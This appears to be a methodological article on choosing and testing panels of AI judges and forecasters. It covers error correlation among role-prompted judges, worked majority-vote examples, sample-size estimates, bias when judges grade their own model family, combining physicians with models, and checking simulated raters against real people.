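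*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested roles on a much newer model. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, each given a different role, decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. They judged alone, read one another's arguments, and then gave final verdicts. A fixed set of rules combined these verdicts.

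Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so roles and discussion may not have caused these differences. On the dataset where the panel led by 8.5 points, it trailed by 1.3 points when Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge.

The judges' errors correlated at 0.86 between the advocate and the domain expert, 0.65 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.52 between the sceptic and the advocate. By the formula for effective votes, three judges with the average of these correlations are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. Discussion may have made their errors more similar, but second-round arguments mostly repeated what the judges had already read.

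### A new threshold or new information?

Ji distinguishes two ways a prompt can change a verdict. The prompt can lead the judge to detect something it had missed, or make the judge stricter or more lenient about what it had already detected.

Suppose a model internally scores how well the evidence supports each claim, from 0 to 100. A lenient prompt makes it accept claims that score above 50, a neutral prompt those above 60, and a strict prompt those above 70. The three judges will disagree about every claim that scores between 50 and 70, so they look like a varied panel. But their majority verdict will always match the neutral judge's, so the panel costs three times as much to run without changing any verdicts.

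Prompts often change how strict AI judges are. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one lowered the judges' leniency rate from 81% to 52%, but accuracy stayed about the same. If a judge rejects too many good answers, though, a more lenient prompt will make it more accurate without the need for a panel.

Even error correlation can't always show whether a judge is applying a different threshold or adding new information. Suppose two judges each assess 100 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones. In the first column below, they notice the same things, but judge A is stricter. In the second, they are equally strict but notice different things.

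| | Different strictness | Different information |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims that only A gets right | 0 | 6 |
| Supported claims that only B gets right | 12 | 6 |
| Unsupported claims that only A gets right | 12 | 6 |
| Unsupported claims that only B gets right | 0 | 6 |
| Claims that both get wrong | 16 | 16 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 86% | 86% |
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two pairs are equally accurate, disagree equally often and have the same error correlation. They differ only when supported and unsupported claims are scored separately. If A is just stricter than B, it never accepts a supported claim that B rejects. If the judges notice different things, each is right about some claims of both kinds that the other gets wrong.

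An organiser should therefore take items with the same correct answer and measure how often each prompt produces the right answer where the other produces a wrong one. Chance will produce some of these cases, because a model may answer the same prompt differently when run again. The organiser should therefore run each prompt twice and check that these cases are more common between two different prompts than between two runs of the same prompt.

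Ji's results mostly look like effects of changing how strict the judges are. An automatic search rewrote the three roles and produced seven alternative panels. The best one raised accuracy on 120 claims from 53% to 59%, and the original panel had declined to decide every claim it gained. None of the versions judged the remaining 49 claims correctly, so no vote among them could have beaten the best one. On one dataset the sceptic's and the advocate's errors correlated at only 0.29, which Ji takes as a sign of useful diversity. But one role's instructions favour rejection and the other's favour acceptance, so a difference in strictness could also explain the low correlation.

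Combining different models can also help when their levels of strictness offset each other. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding a second stage of checking improved a judge's accuracy by 10 points when the judge and the second stage had the least similar errors, and by 3 points when their errors were most similar. The difference came from pairing a model reluctant to decide with a more decisive one. The evidence is tentative because there were only six arrangements.

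For probability forecasts, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly distinguishes spread-out forecasts from independent errors. It fitted a statistical rule for combining forecasts from 15 models. A model's weight in that rule correlated with how much its errors differed from the others' (0.48) but was almost unrelated to its accuracy rank (−0.08). A persona that only scatters a model's forecasts would add spread without making its errors more useful to the combined forecast.

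Persona prompts on evaluative questions need a different check because there are no errors to compare. An organiser can ask real members of a group to rate a sample of items, then see whether a prompt naming that group brings the model's ratings closer to theirs than a prompt naming another group does. If both prompts help equally, they have only corrected the model's general tendency to rate too high or too low, and naming the particular group made no difference.

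## How should a panel of AI evaluators be chosen?

Before comparing models or prompts, an organiser has to decide whether the panel should find a correct answer or represent a population. The organiser can use items with trusted answers to test a panel that checks a chatbot's dosage advice. But if the panel rates how insulting jokes are, the only way to test it is to compare its ratings with those of the people it is meant to represent.

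### Collecting trusted answers

For a factual panel, the next step is to collect items whose answers don't come from the candidate judges. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because some of its "correct" answers are ones GPT-4o and Claude agreed on, so testing those models on it would partly compare them with their own opinions.

The items should resemble the panel's future work, with a similar mix of easy and hard cases, and they should be new to the models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) ensured its items were new by asking models to rank 30 crowdfunding projects that were still raising money, so nobody yet knew the results.

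AI judges can only partly replace trusted labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A project that would need 400 expert labels without an AI judge would still need at least 200 with such a judge.

Each candidate then judges every item separately, using the prompt it would have on the panel. The organiser should record which items each candidate gets wrong, because total scores don't show whether two candidates get the same items wrong.

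### A worked example with 100 items

Suppose judge A errs on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions, B on 12 and C on 20. A and B share nine errors, A and C share two, B and C share two, and all three are wrong on one question. The majority is wrong whenever at least two judges are. Adding up the three overlaps counts the question that all three get wrong three times, so two have to come off:

9 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 11 errors

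The panel is therefore worse than A alone. Now replace B with D, which errs on 16 questions. D shares two errors with A and three with C, and all three are again wrong on one question:

2 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 5 errors

| | A with B and C | A with C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the other two correct A | 0 | 7 |
| Questions where the other two wrongly overrule A | 1 | 2 |
| Errors by A alone | 10 | 10 |
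| Errors by the panel | 11 | 5 |

Evaluator B repeats nine of evaluator A's ten mistakes and C repeats the tenth, so B and C never outvote A when it is wrong. D is less accurate than B, but its errors overlap with the others' only about as often as chance would predict, so replacing B with D could make the panel more accurate. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about forecasters.

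### How reliable are these counts?

A and D shared only two errors, and such a small count depends heavily on luck. Over thousands of similar questions, they might both be wrong on anywhere from 0.2% to 7% (the 95% confidence interval). If their individual error rates stayed the same, the correlation between their errors could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

The comparison between A and the new panel is also uncertain. They give different answers on only nine questions, and the panel gets seven of these right while A gets two. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time. The organiser would need about 280 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

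Kohli's data suggest a similar number. When Kohli drew smaller samples from the 1,000 items, the estimated number of effective votes became stable once samples reached about 200–300 items. That estimate averages over 36 pairs of judges, so estimating the correlation for any one pair would require more items.

The 280 questions also have to be new, because choosing the panel with the best score favours lucky panels. Suppose ten panels each have a true error rate of 8% and their results are unrelated. The best of them will get only about four of the 100 questions wrong, so an organiser who reported that figure would be reporting half the true error rate.

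### Choosing members by what they add

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, chose a forecasting team in much the same way as the worked example. Five models forecast 113 yes-or-no events, and the researchers tried all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one. The best team took two forecasts from a specially trained version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

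Grok 4 was only third in individual accuracy, but excluding it lowered the best possible team score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two were nearly interchangeable. However, the researchers, who work for a forecasting company, picked the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they gave no confidence intervals. The team's score is therefore probably too high, and the ranking of its members could change on new questions.

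An organiser can also test a panel by removing one member at a time. When Kohli did this with the nine judges on MNLI, accuracy rose in six cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy most, by 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), although it slightly reduced the number of effective votes. An organiser should therefore choose members by the panel's accuracy and use the error correlations to understand the result.

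In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting site Metaculus ranked bots (automated forecasters built on language models) on one set of questions, then compared teams of the top-ranked bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions. A score of 0 would mean that a team matched the professionals. The top bot alone scored −4.5, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small teams. The results were too noisy to show which size between two and ten was best.

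A large team also did worse in the summer tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### Why elaborate weights can fail

Once the members are chosen, calculating the ideal weight for each from a sample of their errors can make the panel less accurate than its best member. Suppose two judges make numerical estimates with error standard deviations of 10 and 11, and their errors correlate at 0.85. The best weights are 81% and 19%, which reduce the better judge's error variance by only about 1%. If the correlation in the organiser's sample happens to be 0.95, the formula gives weights of 138% and −38%. On new items, those weights would make the error variance 10% higher than the better judge's alone.

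This instability is probably one reason why the correlation-based weights in Kohli's study improved accuracy on some datasets but reduced it on AlphaNLI. Equal weights are a sensible default. Other weights are worth using only if they prove more accurate than both equal weights and the best single judge on items that weren't used to set the weights.

### Judges that grade their own family's answers

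If the panel will grade text that other models wrote, the organiser should also check whether judges favour their own company's models, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study of correlated errors.

An AI judge may give its own model family high scores because those answers are better, so the test for bias is to compare its scores with people's. Suppose people give the family's answers an average of 7.0 out of 10 and a rival's answers 6.8, while the judge gives them 8.0 and 7.2. The judge overrates its own family by 1.0 point and the rival by 0.4, which gives its family an unfair advantage of 0.6 points.

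The usual remedy is to stop each judge from grading its own family, but this can create a new bias. Suppose three judges are equally fair, but one of them, X, marks everything a point lower than the other two. X's family is graded only by the other two judges, so it gets a normal average. Each of the other families is graded by X and one other judge, so its average is half a point lower.

Ideally, the same judges grade every answer and come from model families that aren't being compared. If that isn't possible, the organiser should first use the trusted items to correct for each judge's strictness. Even then, a judge from another company may share the graded model's mistakes, as the high correlation between Claude and Gemini in Kohli's data suggests.

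### When a model is updated

An update that improves a judge can still make its panel less accurate. Suppose A's new version errs on 8 questions instead of 10, but shares six errors with D instead of two. If the other overlaps stay the same, the panel of A, C and D now errs on 6 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 9 questions, up from five before the update and one more than A alone.

When a model on the panel is updated, the organiser only has to rerun that model, because the other judges' recorded answers are still valid. But test items become less useful each time they are used to choose a panel, and newer models may have seen them in training, so some should be replaced each time. Track records can also go out of date quickly. The Metaculus bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

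### Panels of doctors and models

People may make different errors from AI models. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and the researchers asked five models for their own lists: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4.

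Software matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by the weight of whoever wrote the list. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists lupus and then sarcoidosis, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists lymphoma and then lupus. Lupus gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, lymphoma 1.2 and sarcoidosis 0.5, so the pair's first choice is lupus.

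Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and choose the prompts, and measured accuracy on the rest. They then repeated this with different splits.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician's judgement to any model's improved the result. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Mixed groups also did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

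Physicians and models missed different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model, but individual physicians named it in 30–38% of those. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31–51% of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. With tens of thousands of disorders to choose from, wrong answers were spread across many diagnoses, while correct answers all counted toward the same one.

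These gains may be larger than a hospital would see today. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites similar results from Abels and Lenaerts, in which crowds of 2 to 16 that mixed people and models beat crowds of only people or only models.

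### Asking a second person only when needed

Most organisations show people the AI's answer and let them decide. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this with having a person and an AI system judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this method by recombining existing answers from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending.

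Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who received correct advice that contradicted them accepted it only 34% of the time. They rejected bad advice more often than the second person did (80% of the time, compared with 47%), but this helped less because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

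This method requires a second opinion in only 22–49% of cases, so Berger and colleagues suggest that the most skilled people provide those opinions.

A panel of AI judges can also send the items it disagrees on to people. In Kohli's MNLI data, people reviewing every disputed item could correct 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have to judge 681 of the 1,000 items. They would not see the other 29 errors, because the AI judges were unanimous on those items.

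### Do people still add accuracy as models improve?

For yes-or-no questions, Berger and colleagues' method gives the same result as a majority vote between the AI and two people, so the condition for outvoting the best doctor applies. If errors are independent and the AI is right 77% of the time, the people must be right more than 65% of the time for the panel to beat the AI alone. That threshold rises to 81% if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to 91% if it is right 99% of the time.

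AI models have improved quickly at forecasting. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the professionals beat the top ten bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical extrapolation.

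People can improve a panel of AI evaluators even when the models are just as accurate. If two equally accurate forecasters' errors correlate at 0.8, averaging their forecasts still reduces the expected squared error by 10%. Studies that combine human and model forecasts are more useful than contests between them, because a contest doesn't measure that correlation.

*ForecastGym* (2026) combined the average forecast of four models with prices from prediction markets.

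| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

Combining the models' forecasts with the market's produced forecasts that were much better than the models' alone but no better than the market's alone. Giving the models a smaller weight would not have helped, because the Brier score of a blend follows a parabola as the weight changes, and the parabola through these scores shows that the score worsens as soon as the models get any weight.

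*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the opposite for a more elaborate system that searches the news and reconciles several forecasts. That system was also less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's beat the market alone. But clear improvements on a market price seem to be rare. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten the market prices they were shown. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came closest.

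Adding one person to a model can have a different effect from adding a market, which is a large crowd. In the crowdfunding study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the 30 projects correlated at 0.74 with the money they went on to raise, compared with 0.45 for the best of three business-school experts. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. An equal average would have beaten the model only if the two rankings had correlated with each other at less than about 0.29. With 30 projects and three experts, this is only one example of a person lowering accuracy. An organiser should test people on the trusted items like any other candidate, and keep them if they improve the panel.

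### Checking simulated raters against real people

When a panel has to represent opinion, the organiser needs to check it against trusted items that members of the relevant group have rated. A persona prompt can exaggerate a group's views or hide its disagreements, so the organiser has to compare the spread of ratings as well as the average. The organiser also has to check each group separately, because a panel that matches the general public may still misrepresent a minority.

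Kohli compared the spread of the nine judges' labels with the spread of labels from the hundred people who rated each item. On average, 27% of the panel's votes would have had to change to match the people's. The figure was 19% on the items that divided people least and 35% on those that divided them most.

Such figures need a human benchmark, because a small sample of real people doesn't match the population perfectly either. If opinion is split 50%, 30% and 20% between three labels, nine random people would be off by about 18% on average. The organiser can find the benchmark by randomly splitting the human raters in half. A simulated panel should match one half about as well as a sample of the same size from the other half does.

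The number of human ratings needed depends on what the organiser wants to know. About 96 members of a group must rate a remark to estimate, within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share of that group that finds it offensive. An estimate within 5 points requires about 384.

Checking whether a simulated group is too strict or too lenient on average takes fewer people, as long as each rates a varied set of remarks. In Sap and colleagues' study, people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.87 on a five-point scale. With that much variation, about 73 people per group would be enough to estimate the group's average to within 0.2 points, and about 290 to within 0.1. Collecting extra ratings from the same few people would not make up for having too few people.

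Simulated ratings can reduce the number of these human ratings that the organiser needs. The model rates a large number of remarks, and the organiser corrects the average of its ratings by subtracting its average error on the remarks that people have also rated. The fraction of human ratings saved is at most the square of the correlation between the model's ratings and individual people's. At a correlation of 0.5, the organiser could collect up to 25% fewer human ratings for the same precision, and at 0.3 only 9% fewer.
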